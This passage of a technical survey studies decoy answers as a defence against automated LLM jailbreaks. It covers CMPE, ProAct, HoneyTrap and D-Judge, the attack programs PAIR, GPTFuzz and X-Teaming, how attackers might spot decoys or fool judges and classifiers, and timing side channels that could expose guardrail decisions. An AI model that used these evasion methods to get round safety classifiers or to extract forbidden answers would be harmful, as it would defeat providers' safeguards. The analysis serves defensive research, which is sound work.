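To estimate these probabilities, Soosahabi and Namsani gave six automated judges a harmful answer and a decoy for each of 500 requests. The judges missed 1% to 21% of the harmful answers and accepted 43% to 98% of the decoys. On average, they missed about 7% and accepted about 72%, so $a = 0.1$ and $g = 0.7$ are reasonable values for these judges.

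The value of $b$ is less certain. The researchers used the same tests to estimate how often the judges would miss harmful answers if used as detectors. But the harmful answers in these tests were undisguised, and the researchers edited and retested 47 of them until most judges gave them high scores. A detector would probably miss more of the disguised answers that attackers try to obtain. Decoys add most when the detector is already good. If $b$ were 0.3, about 36% of the candidates would be real, and five checks would find one with a probability of up to 89%. If $b$ were 0.01, only 1.3% would be real, and even fifty checks would succeed less than half the time.

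The assumption that attempts are independent also matters, because a detector may miss some requests almost every time and catch others almost every time. In one of the paper's calculations, the same judge served as both the detector and the attacker's judge, and missed 1.1% of harmful answers on average. If those misses were spread evenly over the requests, an attacker making 100 attempts against blocking would have about a 67% chance of succeeding at least once. When the researchers calculated this chance separately for each request and averaged them, they got 41%.

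The model also leaves out learning. An attacker who uses earlier replies to improve each prompt should evade the detector more easily as the search goes on, so $b$ should rise. Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Defense Against LLM Jailbreak*, looked at 100 automated attacks that eventually got past an input filter. Twelve succeeded at the first step, 36 by the third, 80 by the fourth and all by the fifth. The researchers attribute this rise to what the attacker learned from refusals. However, they counted only attacks that succeeded, so some of the rise would have appeared even if the prompts had not improved.

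### Writing a harmless answer that looks harmful

Judges often respond to tone and structure as well as content, and decoys exploit this. Soosahabi and Namsani's method, CMPE, starts with one or two cooperative-sounding sentences. It then shuffles the words of the request, adds filler words and has a small language model expand the result to about 200 words. The text stays close to the subject but contains no usable instructions. Finally, CMPE asks a detailed follow-up question, as a helpful assistant might. When the researchers left out this question, the judge they used gave the decoys noticeably lower scores.

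They also tried asking a model directly for harmless but misleading answers. They used a model whose tendency to refuse had been suppressed, since ordinary models often decline to work with harmful requests. Some of its highest-scoring replies were actually harmful. When the model did follow the instruction, the judge often dismissed the reply as irrelevant. A provider therefore can't assume that a reply is harmless just because it asked the model for a decoy.

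Zhao and colleagues reduced this risk in their system, ProAct, by giving the model that writes the decoys only a short summary of the request's subject, not the request itself. Many of the decoys contain a meaningless string presented as the complete instructions in coded form, for example as emoji or in Base64, which represents data as letters, digits and a few symbols.

ProAct then tests the decoy on a stand-in for the attacker's judge. If the stand-in rates the decoy safe, the decoy writer gets the reasons and tries again, up to a fixed number of attempts. In one experiment, 91% of decoys eventually passed when the writer could use any method, compared with 73% to 84% when it was limited to one type of code. A decoy tuned to one judge might fail with another, so Zhao and colleagues also scored 100 decoys with a judge prompt from a different line of research. The average score was 4.52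 out of 5 with GPT-5 running that prompt.

The decoy writer's strength seems to matter more than the stand-in judge's. Replacing a small model with GPT-5 as the writer cut attack success from 35% to 19%, while a similar change to the stand-in judge cut it only from 20% to 17%.

*HoneyTrap* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a more gradual approach, meant for attackers who begin with innocent questions and slowly reveal what they want. It uses four copies of a language model with different instructions. One delays and gives vague replies, another writes technical-sounding text that suggests the attacker is getting close, a third records the attacker's tactics, and the last coordinates the others. HoneyTrap is meant to prolong the conversation so that the attacker wastes time and computing power, whereas CMPE and ProAct are usually meant to make the attacker stop early, satisfied with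 a false success. The provider also pays to generate HoneyTrap's replies.

### What happened in tests

Soosahabi and Namsani tested CMPE with three automated attack programs. PAIR uses a language model to rewrite a prompt based on a judge's scores. GPTFuzz alters a collection of prompt templates, much as software testers feed a program varied inputs to find bugs. AutoDAN-Turbo builds a library of strategies that have worked before. They ran each program with the same 50 harmful goals against two small models, Vicuna-13B and a version of Llama 3 with its refusals suppressed. They used the safety classifier Llama Guard to select which answers to block or replace.

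The table shows how many of the 50 runs ended with the attack program reporting success, and how many of those reports were correct. Two other language models checked each report that wasn't based on a decoy, and the researchers settled any disagreements by hand.

| Attack program | Model attacked | Claimed, with blocking | Real, with blocking | Claimed, with decoys | Real, with decoys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
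| GPTFuzz | Vicuna | 23 | 10 | 48 | 0 |
| GPTFuzz | Llama 3, refusals suppressed | 22 | 10 | 48 | 1 |
| PAIR | Vicuna | 8 | 5 | 43 | 0 |
| PAIR | Llama 3, refusals suppressed | 12 | 5 | 47 | 0 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | Vicuna | 6 | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | Llama 3, refusals suppressed | 13 | 8 | 26 | 0 |

When decoys replaced blocking, verified success fell from 20% to 0–2% for GPTFuzz, from 10% to 0% for PAIR, and from 6% and 16% to 0% in the two AutoDAN-Turbo comparisons. Each rate is based on 50 runs, so a count of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%, and a difference of five successes to none could be chance. But success was lower with decoys in all six comparisons, which together had 41 real successes with blocking and one with decoys.

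The judges were unreliable even before the researchers introduced decoys. The programs reported 84 successes against blocking, of which 43 were false. With decoys, they reported 217 successes, of which one was real.

These programs normally stop as soon as their judge reports a success. GPTFuzz ran for 34 to 38 rounds on average against blocking but only six or seven against decoys. The experiment therefore tests an attacker who accepts the first apparent success. An attacker who rejected it and resumed the search would get more chances, and under the model their success rate would rise with each extra check.

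Zhao and colleagues tested ProAct on more models and attacks. They ran four attack programs on six models, using four sets of harmful requests, for 96 combinations. The attacks' reported success rate was below 5% in 48 combinations with ProAct, compared with 18 without it. The decoys worked best against PAIR and a related program, TAP. They were less effective against X-Teaming, in which several models plan an attack over a whole conversation. On one set of requests, X-Teaming succeeded 54% to 100% of the time without ProAct, depending on the model, and 9% to 64% of the time with it.

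This is probably partly because ProAct sends a decoy only after the model refuses. A conversation that leads the model to a harmful answer without provoking a refusal never triggers a decoy. Adding an output filter as a second trigger helped a great deal against X-Teaming. On GPT-4.1-mini, success rates fell from 8–26% with the filter alone to 0–2% with ProAct and the filter together. The combination helped much less against DAGR, which tries deliberately varied prompts, and success rates fell only from 44–49% with the filter alone to 30–41%.

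The ProAct figures are weaker evidence than the CMPE figures because they rely on success reports from the attack programs. These programs would report a convincing decoy as a success, so the results depend on how the researchers separated decoys from real answers. If the judges made as many ordinary mistakes as they did in Soosahabi and Namsani's tests, many of the successes reported without ProAct were false too.

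Zhao and colleagues found that 29% to 95% of ProAct's successful defences came from a judge accepting a decoy, with an average of about three-quarters. In the remaining cases, the attack failed for some other reason, such as the model's ordinary safety training.

The HoneyTrap results show even less about decoys. Li and colleagues tested HoneyTrap on 100 attack conversations of three to ten turns, with four models from 2023 and 2024. With HoneyTrap, 6% to 14% of the conversations produced a harmful answer, depending on the model, compared with 11% to 26% with the best competing defence on each model. But the conversations came from a prepared collection, so the main test measured whether HoneyTrap's replies were safe and did not measure whether they would mislead an attacker who was adapting to them.

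Li and colleagues also report that HoneyTrap misled attackers in 53% to 67% of conversations, while competing defences did so in at most 32%. They counted a conversation as misled if judges gave at least one reply exactly 2 on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5 (highly harmful). This measure seems to count vague answers rather than decoys, because an attacker's program looking for a 4 or a 5 would treat a reply scored 2 as a failed attempt and try again.

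### Misleading the search without a false answer

A decoy can hinder an attacker by making them stop too early, or by giving a bad prompt a good score and so misdirecting later attempts. *D-Judge* (Gong, Wei and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for the second effect, though its defence sends no false answers.

D-Judge rewrites every reply before the user sees it. The rewriting is meant to keep the meaning but change how harmful the text sounds, for example by removing hedges and turning descriptions into commands. A harmless early reply then gets a high score from the attacker's judge, and the attacker builds on a prompt that achieved nothing. The researchers trained the rewriter on pairs of texts that had the same meaning but to which Llama Guard assigned different probabilities of being unsafe. A separate language model checks that the original and the rewrite each imply the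 other, and D-Judge tries up to five times to produce a version that passes.

D-Judge's replies aren't decoys in the strict sense, because it treats all users alike and preserves the content. It also offers no direct protection once the model has written a harmful answer, because the rewritten answer is still harmful. It can only make the attacker less likely to get such an answer.

D-Judge's designers tested five conversational attacks on GPT-4o with 159 harmful goals. The average success rate was 58.3% with no defence, 42.4% with ProAct, 40.4% with the best conventional filter and 8.6% with D-Judge. ProAct reduced the success rate of the X-Teaming attack from 73.0% to 43.0%, but that of the Crescendo attack only from 81.8% to 72.9%. Crescendo starts with harmless questions and escalates slowly, so it may give ProAct fewer refusals to replace. Another team might have set up ProAct differently.

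Two further experiments with X-Teaming separate early stopping from misdirection. X-Teaming succeeded 73.0% of the time with no defence and 17.0% of the time against the normal D-Judge. When Gong and colleagues made the attack continue after reaching the maximum score, its success rose to 30.8%. They also trained a version of D-Judge that makes replies sound less harmful, which should make the attack less likely to stop early. Against this version, X-Teaming took more steps and succeeded 34.8% of the time. If early stopping fully explained D-Judge's effect, success should have returned to about 73% in both experiments.

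CMPE may have had a similar effect on AutoDAN-Turbo's attack on Vicuna. The program accepted only five decoys in 50 runs and searched for about as long as before, but found no real successes. It had found only three against blocking, though, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

Gong and colleagues judged success by GPT-4o's original reply when the attack ended, because the rewriting could fool a judge. This avoids counting harmless text as a success, but it misses any harm the rewriting causes. Under its instructions, the rewriter may not add facts, but it must remove warnings and present the material as direct steps. If the original reply contained some dangerous information, the new version could be easier to use. A provider would need to test the rewritten replies as well, judging them by what they enable someone to do rather than how they sound.

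Decoys can also mislead an attacker only if the attacker searches for a working prompt by querying the protected model. An attacker can instead perfect a prompt on another model and send it to the protected one only once. In Soosahabi and Namsani's model, such a prompt has a 5% chance of getting a harmful answer past the detector when $b = 0.05$, whether the provider uses refusals or decoys. Gong and colleagues likewise expect D-Judge to do little against prompts prepared elsewhere.

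## Whether an attacker can recognise a decoy

The argument for decoys holds only if the detector catches most attempts, the attacker's judge mistakes decoys for successes, checking an answer properly takes a lot of resources, and the attacker can't learn to tell decoys from real answers. Most tests so far used attack programs that weren't designed to handle decoys, so the results are weak evidence about attackers who expect them.

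### Catching most attempts

The system sends a decoy only when its detector fires, so an attacker who can reliably evade the detector gets real answers and has no decoys to recognise. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) reports that adaptive attacks can push the hit rate of existing detectors close to zero. The attackers there knew the detector and optimised their prompts against it, which someone with only black-box access can't do directly. But Davies and colleagues' search got past deployed safeguards knowing only whether each request was flagged. Decoys would hide whether a request was flagged only if the attacker couldn't recognise them.

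Detectors can also make systematic mistakes. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, added short refusal phrases to harmful answers and left the rest of the text unchanged. For 37.7% of 282 harmful answers, at least one of three phrases changed the verdict of the safety classifier WildGuard-7B from harmful to harmless. Adding sentences that didn't express a refusal changed the verdict for only 0.7%. This is probably because all 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts in the classifier's training data were labelled harmless. The refusal phrases barely affected two classifiers trained on more varied safe answers.

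Refusal phrases make a classifier label harmful answers as harmless. Decoys rely on the opposite error, in which the classifier labels a harmless answer as harmful. A provider whose detector is misled by refusal phrases would let some harmful answers through, and an attacker using the same classifier as a judge would discard them.

### Judges that accept empty answers

Researchers have known for years that automated judges count too many replies as successful jailbreaks. StrongREJECT, introduced in 2024, is a scoring guide for "empty" jailbreaks, in which a model stops refusing but gives nothing useful. A language model uses the guide to judge whether a reply refuses and how specific and convincing it is.

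When Soosahabi and Namsani ran StrongREJECT on GPT-OSS-120B, it still accepted 63% of decoys. Llama Guard was the easiest of their six judges to fool. This is consistent with *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark paper that compared judges with human ratings and found that Llama Guard marks many harmless answers as unsafe.

The choice of judge can matter more than the attack. In *Did the LLM Answer the Question?*, Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana (2026) ran one attack with three language models as judges. The reported success rate was 6% with one judge and 88% with another given the same instructions. All three judges were small, with 8 to 12 billion parameters, so larger models may agree more.

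Davis and colleagues then built a judge that reconstructs the request from the reply. A language model sees only the reply and writes the request it would answer. In a separate call, the model writes five requests that resemble the original but ask for something slightly different. The judge compares the reconstruction with each of the five and decides whether either one matches the original. The reply counts as a success only if the judge picks the reconstruction in most of these comparisons. This reduced the gap between the three models from 82 percentage points to 12.

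Such a judge should be harder to fool with a decoy that stays on the subject but provides no instructions, because it rates what the reply supplies, regardless of tone. Davis and colleagues didn't test it on decoys, and they warn that attackers might be able to optimise against it. It also misses many real successes. On a scale from 0 to 1, its average error was at most 0.012 for three kinds of refusal, but 0.43 for full answers and 0.52 for incomplete ones.

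An attacker may be able to tolerate those misses. A judge that discards half of the real answers doubles the number of attempts needed to find one, which matters little if attempts are easy to make. If each attempt risks losing an account, the extra attempts could make the judge impractical.

The high scores for ProAct's decoys may partly reflect the test setup. Zhao and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini as the attacker and the attacker's judge, and apparently also as the decoy writer and the stand-in judge. A decoy that has passed one copy of a model is likely to pass another copy, even one with different instructions. Their check with GPT-5 suggests that some of the effect carries over.

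### When checking is cheap

Soosahabi and Namsani's limit on the attacker's success assumes that the attacker can properly check only a few attempts. They exclude settings where the attacker can verify every attempt directly and easily, such as an attack to obtain a key. If the system returns a false key, the attacker tries it, sees that it doesn't work and keeps searching.

Code is often easy to check too. In *Decoy Images Amplify Caption-Mediated Defenses Against Encoded Jailbreaks* (2026), four judges scored the same stored replies to requests for attack code, and the attack success rates they reported differed by a factor of two to four. The judges differed in whether they counted a program that runs but lacks the harmful part as a success. An attacker who ran the program would see whether it did what they wanted.

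ProAct's coded decoys are similarly easy to expose, because decoding a Base64 string takes only a moment.

Other technical claims are much harder to check. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify*, studied 300 runs in which an AI agent looked for security flaws in open-source software. Checking a suspected flaw took 11.1 times as long as suspecting it, and the agent abandoned 63% of the checks it started. A crash proves that the flaw exists, but the flaw may still exist if an attempt to cause a crash fails.

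Their defence, RedHerring, makes use of this difference. It adds five fake flaws to a program, each behind a condition that no input can satisfy. One such condition asks for a number whose square leaves a remainder of $A$ when divided by $N$:

$$x^2 \equiv A \pmod{N}$$

If $N = 15$ and $A = 2$, no such number exists, because squares leave only the remainders 0, 1, 4, 6, 9 and 10 when divided by 15. Anyone can confirm this by trying fifteen values. RedHerring instead makes $N$ the product of two large secret primes. The defender can use the primes to prove that the condition can never be met, but no known method lets an attacker prove this in a reasonable time without the primes. With the fake flaws in place, agents built on five different models found 39% to 60% fewer real flaws within the same limits.

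A decoy answer in ordinary language has no secret proof of this kind. If the provider can tell the text is false, so can anyone who knows the subject equally well.

### When checking is costly

An attacker may need expertise, equipment and days of work to check whether specialist instructions are correct, and a failed attempt may not show which step was wrong.

Russinovich (2026), in *Fool's Gold*, measured how much it helps an attacker to be able to check a model's answers. He trained open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and edit to remove refusals, so that after such an edit they would tend to answer dangerous questions fluently but get a critical detail wrong. In the seven models that met his criteria, 51% to 90% of the answers had a fatal flaw, as judged by a language model.

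Russinovich then drew 64 answers to each question from one model, Qwen3-14B, and combined them by majority vote. Voting recovered a fully usable procedure for 8.3% of the questions. An attacker who could also check whether each proposed detail was correct would have recovered one for 41.7%. Voting recovered considerably more from some other models. An attacker with black-box access can't edit the model and may not be able to ask 64 times, but would face the same problem of picking out the correct details.

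These results concern decoys that contain specific false claims. CMPE's decoys contain no usable instructions, and in HoneyTrap, Li and colleagues instruct the model that misleads attackers to be both vague and "excessively detailed". A reader can tell that such a reply lacks substance without testing it in a laboratory. Dismissing it may take a minute, whereas confirming that a real answer works may take days. In the earlier example, an attacker needed about 16 checks to find one real answer. If the 15 checks on decoys take a minute each, they take up 15 minutes of the attacker's time.

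An automated attack may still stop at a decoy or build on one if nobody reads its output until the end. The attacker can avoid much of this by reading the apparent successes as they come in.

### Attackers who expect decoys

Soosahabi and Namsani tested two ways an attacker might adapt, one of which is to combine several judges. They accepted a reply only if at least three, or at least four, of their six judges scored it above a threshold between 0.7 and 0.9. The table shows the share of decoys each rule accepted and the share of harmful answers it rejected. The last four columns give the upper limit on the attacker's chance of success after many attempts, for a detector that misses 5% or 1% of harmful answers and an attacker who can check one candidate or five.

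| Judges needed | Threshold | Decoys accepted | Harmful answers rejected | 5% missed, 1 check | 5% missed, 5 checks | 1% missed, 1 check | 1% missed, 5 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 6 | 0.7 | 71% | 3% | 6.7% | 29.3% | 1.4% | 6.6% |
| 3 of 6 | 0.8 | 44% | 4% | 10.3% | 41.9% | 2.2% | 10.3% |
| 3 of 6 | 0.9 | 31% | 8% | 13.5% | 51.6% | 2.9% | 13.7% |
| 4 of 6 | 0.7 | 42% | 10% | 10.1% | 41.4% | 2.1% | 10.2% |
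| 4 of 6 | 0.8 | 16% | 12% | 22.5% | 72.0% | 5.3% | 23.7% |
| 4 of 6 | 0.9 | 8% | 18% | 35.0% | 88.4% | 9.4% | 38.9% |

A stricter rule rejects more decoys but also discards more real successes, a trade-off that strongly favours the attacker. With a detector that misses 5%, an attacker using the loosest rule needs about 21 attempts and 15 checks to find one real answer. With the strictest rule, they need about 24 attempts and three checks, and the extra attempts would set off only three or four more flags.

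The harmful answers in this test were direct and easy to recognise, so the strictest rule would probably reject more than 18% of the disguised answers that real attacks produce. Even if it rejected 60%, the attacker would need about 50 attempts and five checks. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the penalty for each flag, so decoys work better alongside bans and query limits.

None of the six judges was built to spot decoys. An attacker could train one to do so, because the system gives examples of decoys to anyone whose requests it flags. Russinovich found that classifiers trained on many labelled answers could filter out false ones, but only by discarding many answers. A provider can respond by changing its decoys or by testing them on several judges before sending them, but it has to guess which judge the attacker will use.

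In their other test, Soosahabi and Namsani changed the judge in the attack program PAIR. They added instructions that the system might return cooperative, on-topic replies with no usable content, and that these should get a low score. When the judge first scored a reply as a success, the program sent the same prompt three times and accepted the result only if at least two of the replies passed.

They ran this version against Vicuna with the same 50 goals and the same detector as before. It reported eight successes against blocking, of which five were real, and 37 against decoys, of which two were real and 35 were decoys. The original PAIR had accepted 43 decoys and found no real successes. The warning therefore helped a little, and the search ran for 26 rounds on average instead of 20. The difference between five real successes against blocking and two against decoys could easily be chance,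 as could the difference between two with the warning and none without it.

Repeating the query may have helped little. If a judge accepts each decoy with a probability of 70%, independently of the others, at least two out of three will pass 78% of the time. Majority voting helps only when the judge rejects most decoys. If it accepted 30%, at least two out of three would pass only 22% of the time.

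PAIR is also a limited stand-in for a determined attacker. The researchers changed the judge's instructions and the stopping rule but not PAIR's search method, and nobody read the replies during the run. No independent team appears to have published a test of decoy answers against an attacker designed to recognise them. Gong and colleagues tested ProAct independently, but with existing attack programs.

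RedHerring provides some evidence that decoys can still work when attackers know about them. Decoys reduced the number of real flaws one model found by 60% when it had no warning, and by 37% when Zhang and colleagues told it that the software might contain fake flaws. The warning also made the model find fewer flaws in software without decoys, presumably because it dismissed some real ones. Suspicion could similarly lead someone attacking a language model to discard real answers. But RedHerring's designers ran this test themselves, on a single model, and its decoys are hard to disprove for a mathematical reason that doesn't apply to text.

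### Whether better judges would end the defence

Judges will probably improve. Feng, Zang and colleagues reduced the errors that refusal phrases cause in classifiers by suppressing a few of their internal components, without retraining them. Across seven classifiers, the average share of harmful answers affected by these errors fell from 16.4% to 3.4%. A weakness that made judges accept decoys might be just as easy to fix once identified.

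The provider can use the same improvements in its detector. In the table, an attacker who moves from the loosest rule to the strictest raises the limit for one check from 6.7% to 35.0%. If the detector's misses fall from 5% to 1% at the same time, the limit rises only to 9.4%. However, the detector has to recognise harmful answers in any disguise, while the attacker's judge can specialise in one provider's decoys.

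If judges learned to reject nearly all decoys, the limit would approach 100% and decoys would stop few attackers beyond those ordinary blocking already stops. An attacker who recognises a decoy still doesn't get the forbidden answer, so the decoy works like a refusal. But the provider would bear the expense of writing it and risk misleading honest users.

### Consistent and harmless

A decoy also has to agree with the system's other replies. Real answers to the same question may differ in wording but usually agree on the main facts, whereas decoys written separately may contradict each other. PAIR's repeated query didn't test for contradictions, because the judge scored each reply on its own.

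A provider could store each decoy and return it when the same request arrives again. To answer reworded or related questions consistently, it would need a record of every false claim it had made. *AgentSnare* (2026), a defence against AI agents that break into websites, keeps such a record for a simulated computer system. The record lists every invented object, its properties and any changes the attacker has made, so that a file looks the same when the attacker returns to it.

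That works because the simulated system is self-contained. Decoy instructions about a real subject also have to be consistent with textbooks and with the model's truthful answers to harmless questions. A single false claim in a decoy may conflict with many true ones, and the provider can't change all of those to match without misleading honest users. Vague decoys avoid most contradictions by claiming little, which also makes them easier to dismiss. Writing and testing a consistent decoy may take so long that the delay reveals the decoy.

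In *Fool's Gold*, Russinovich's training examples always gave the same false value for a given procedure, to protect that value from majority voting. If each answer had contained a different mistake, an attacker could have outvoted the mistakes and recovered the correct procedure.

A specific decoy may also be correct by accident, and the provider would then have given out the forbidden answer. Even a false decoy can be dangerous, because someone who follows wrong instructions for handling a hazardous substance could hurt themselves or others. Russinovich doesn't claim that every false answer from his models is safe, and he leaves how to design decoys that fail safely as an open problem.

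To rule out such accidents, a provider would need an expert to check every decoy that contains specific details, which is the same work it hopes to force on attackers. A decoy without such details is easy for both the provider and the attacker to check. This is probably the most serious objection to using decoys against people who read the replies, but it applies less to unattended automated attacks.

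### What a better experiment would measure

Soosahabi and Namsani haven't tested decoys on people, and suggest doing so in a hacking competition. Such an experiment should use current models and detectors, and compare decoys with uniform refusals, giving attackers the same time, money and number of queries in both cases. It should mainly measure how many real answers attackers obtain and recognise as real. Counting how often a judge accepts a decoy isn't enough, because an attacker may accept several decoys and still find the real answer.

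The attackers should also differ in what they know. *AlcaTRAz* (2026), which presents a defence that examines only prompts, distinguishes attackers who are unaware of any defence, who know that one exists, and who know its exact rule, but its experiments cover only the first kind. An experiment on decoys should include all three kinds and let the best-informed attackers train their own judges on examples. It should also include a group that is warned about decoys but never receives any, to separate the effect of suspicion from the effect of the decoys.

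For each apparent success, the researchers should record how long the attacker took to accept or dismiss it, and how that time varied with the attacker's expertise. They should measure the detector's misses separately for each kind of disguise, since an average can hide a disguise that nearly always works. They should let attackers ask related questions and compare the replies. Experts should check the decoys for accidentally useful or dangerous content. The forbidden answers could be harmless specialist procedures, so that a successful attack would do no damage.

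The experiment would need about 280 runs with each defence, instead of the 50 in existing experiments, to distinguish reliably between success rates of 10% and 4%. The modified PAIR achieved these rates against blocking and decoys respectively.

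## What response times reveal

Even if a decoy reads exactly like an answer, its response time can reveal that it is a decoy. The system does a different amount of work for each way of declining a request, so replies with the same wording can take different lengths of time. Both the person sending the requests and an eavesdropper can measure the difference.

### Where the time goes

A language model takes a moment to read the prompt and then writes one token at a time, so long replies take longer than short ones. If an input classifier blocks the prompt, the model does none of this work. In *CT0* (2026), which describes a model for cybersecurity tasks, predicting from the prompt alone whether the model would refuse took 58 milliseconds (ms), while writing the reply took 2.6 seconds.

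Suppose a system's input classifier also takes 58 ms. Its main model takes half a second to produce its first token and then writes 50 tokens a second. The output classifier adds no delay. The table shows how long a user would wait if each reply arrived in one piece.

| What happens | Total time |
|---|---|
| The input classifier refuses | 0.1 s |
| The model refuses in 50 tokens | 1.6 s |
| The output classifier stops the answer after 250 tokens | 5.6 s |
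| The model refuses, and the system then writes a 250-token decoy | 7.1 s |
| The model answers in 500 tokens | 10.6 s |
| The output classifier stops the answer after 250 tokens, and a fallback model twice as fast writes 500 | 11.1 s |

An attacker who allows for the length of the reply can tell that the decoy is late. It takes 7.1 seconds in total, while a genuine 250-token answer from this system would take 5.6 seconds, a difference of 1.5 seconds. The total isn't suspicious in itself, because real answers vary so much in length. ProAct's decoys would probably be even later, because ProAct tests each draft on a stand-in judge and may rewrite it several times.

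A system that checks some requests more thoroughly than others can also leak information through its response times. The guardrail in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) gives each prompt a harmfulness score. It blocks high-scoring prompts immediately and reviews the model's answer only if the prompt scored in a middle range. The review takes time, so a slightly late answer suggests that the prompt scored in that range. An attacker could use the delay much like a severity rating. In one configuration, the guardrail blocked 24 of 250 harmless prompts and the model refused three more. Even if all 27 refusals had the same wording, the three from the model would have arrived later.

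### A difference of microseconds

Cryptographers had already found that identical error messages aren't enough to prevent leaks. After Vaudenay published his padding attack, other researchers noticed that OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, skipped the authenticity check when the padding was bad, so it returned the padding error sooner. The TLS 1.1 and 1.2 standards therefore called for servers to return a single error for both failures and to run the authenticity check either way. When the padding is bad, however, the server can't tell where the message ends, so the standards had it assume there was no padding. According to the standards, this left "a small timing channel" that was considered too small to exploit.

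In 2013, AlFardan and Paterson's *Lucky Thirteen* showed that an attacker could exploit this timing difference. The authenticity check hashes the message and 13 bytes of header data in 64-byte blocks. Suppose the decrypted data is 64 bytes long and includes a 20-byte authentication tag. If the padding is bad, the server removes only the tag and hashes $13 + 44 = 57$ bytes. If the data ends in two bytes of correct padding, the server removes those too and hashes 55 bytes. The hash function adds at least nine bytes, so 55 bytes just fit into one block, while 57 need a second.

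Hashing the extra block takes a fraction of a microsecond, but the attacker can use that delay to work out whether the padding was correct. The rest of the attack is much like Vaudenay's. AlFardan and Paterson estimated that an attacker on the same local network would need about $2^{23}$ (8.4 million) connections, or about 64 hours, to recover a 16-byte block. With malicious code running in the victim's browser, the estimate fell to about 8,000 connections for each byte of a login cookie.

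Withholding error messages helps only if the attacker has nothing else to time. PolarSSL, another encryption library, sent no error messages for these failures by default. AlFardan and Paterson note that this protected it from their attack, although it broke the TLS standard. In DTLS, a relative of TLS, there may also be no error message, but the attacker can send several altered packets followed by a harmless request and time the reply.

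AlFardan and Paterson changed OpenSSL so that it did the same amount of hashing in every case, using dummy data where necessary. In one test, this cut the timing difference from about 2.5 to 0.32 microseconds. Before the change, an attacker could tell two messages apart with 76% accuracy from a single connection. Afterwards, accuracy was only 68% even with 128 connections. OpenSSL's own patch reduced the difference further but required about 500 lines of new code.

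### How many measurements an attacker needs

The timing differences in language models are thousands of times larger than those in TLS, but response times also vary much more. Suppose two cases differ by $\Delta$ on average, and single measurements in each case have a standard deviation of $\sigma$. The attacker averages $n$ measurements and checks which side of the midpoint the result falls on. The average has a standard deviation of $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. For a 1% chance of error, the midpoint has to be 2.33 of these standard deviations away from the true mean, so

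$$n = \left(\frac{2 \times 2.33\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2 \approx 21.6\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

An attacker needs about 350 measurements to detect a 50 ms difference in response time when the spread is 200 ms, but only one to detect the decoy that arrives 1.5 seconds late.

Suppose the provider adds an independent random delay with a spread of 400 ms. The variances add, so the total spread is $\sqrt{200^2 + 400^2} \approx 447$ ms, and the attacker needs about 1,730 measurements. At ten requests a minute, the attack takes just under three hours instead of 35 minutes. The delay also makes honest users wait an average of 0.4 seconds longer if it follows an exponential distribution, or 0.7 seconds longer if it is uniform.

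The random delay therefore makes the attack take five times as long but does not prevent it. AlFardan and Paterson rejected random delays for TLS for the same reason. The real protection may be weaker than calculated, because network delays usually have a long tail of slow replies. An attacker who compares only the fastest replies in each case may need fewer measurements.

Adding random delay is more useful when the provider also limits queries. An attacker who can collect only ten measurements before losing the account will guess wrong 35% of the time without the delay and 43% with it.

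A provider could also compute the delay from the request and a secret key, so that a repeated request always gets the same delay. Repetition would then average out only the network's noise. To average out a secret delay with a spread of 400 ms, the attacker would need about 1,390 different wordings that the system treats alike. An automated search could produce the wordings, but ensuring that the system treats them all alike would be harder.

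Reducing the difference is better than adding noise, because halving $\Delta$ quadruples the number of measurements an attacker needs without slowing anyone down much. Providers also need to watch for small steps that add to the difference. A provider that wants one fixed refusal sentence, for instance, needs a program to recognise the model's own refusals, and the one in *CT0* takes 47 ms per reply. Running it on only some replies would create a difference close to the 50 ms in this example.

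### Two attacks from 2024

In the best-known timing attacks on language models, an eavesdropper tries to learn what a user is discussing. Carlini and Nasr (2024), in *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference*, exploited methods that providers use to speed up models. One such method is speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all at once. Several tokens arrive together when the draft is right, but they arrive more slowly when the large model has to correct it. The gaps between tokens therefore reveal how predictable the text is.

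Carlini and Nasr recorded these gaps for known requests, trained a classifier on them, and then tried to identify new requests from encrypted traffic. With openly available systems, they could tell medical questions from programming questions 89.5% to 99.8% of the time after ten messages, depending on the speed-up method. With OpenAI's GPT-3.5, they could tell a request for the first 50 numbers from a request for 50 random numbers 94.7% of the time. On the ChatGPT website, they used packet sizes as well as timing, and could tell medical from programming questions after a single message with 79% accuracy for GPT-4 and 82% for GPT-4o.

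The attacks also became more effective as OpenAI made its models faster. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 was equally fast on easy and hard requests, but the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo was twice as fast on easy ones. But a timing profile can go out of date. Carlini and Nasr's profile for GPT-3.5 worked for about a month and then suddenly did no better than chance, probably because OpenAI had changed how it ran the model.

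The tests didn't include refusals. But a refusal made of stock phrases should be easy for the small model to predict, so it would probably stream faster than a technical answer. A fallback model would also have its own timing pattern, which might identify it even if the provider removed the label.

*Time Will Tell* (Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie, 2024) showed that an attacker can learn about a secret from the total response time, even when the reply arrives all at once. This time is roughly proportional to the number of tokens, which can depend on the secret. For example, a model that classifies a review as positive or negative and explains its choice may write longer explanations for one label than for the other.

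On the researchers' own machines, response time and token count were almost perfectly correlated (at least 0.987). For GPT-4o over the internet, the correlation was only 0.37, mostly because the load on OpenAI's servers kept changing. The researchers corrected for this by sending their own requests every minute to measure the current speed. They could then guess GPT-4o's classification correctly 74.7% of the time, compared with about 50% for random guessing.

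Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie point out that the same leak could expose hidden rules. If a model checks a text against its private instructions and explains each violation, the length of the explanation suggests how many rules the text broke. Hiding the explanation wouldn't help if the system still took the time to write it.

Both studies used models that are several generations old, so their success rates are weak evidence about current services. The causes are still relevant because models still generate text token by token and providers have strong reasons to keep making them faster.

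### Prompt caches

Providers also store the work a model has done on the beginning of a prompt, so the model can start answering sooner when a later prompt begins with the same text. When users share this cache, a fast reply can reveal that someone else recently sent a prompt with the same beginning.

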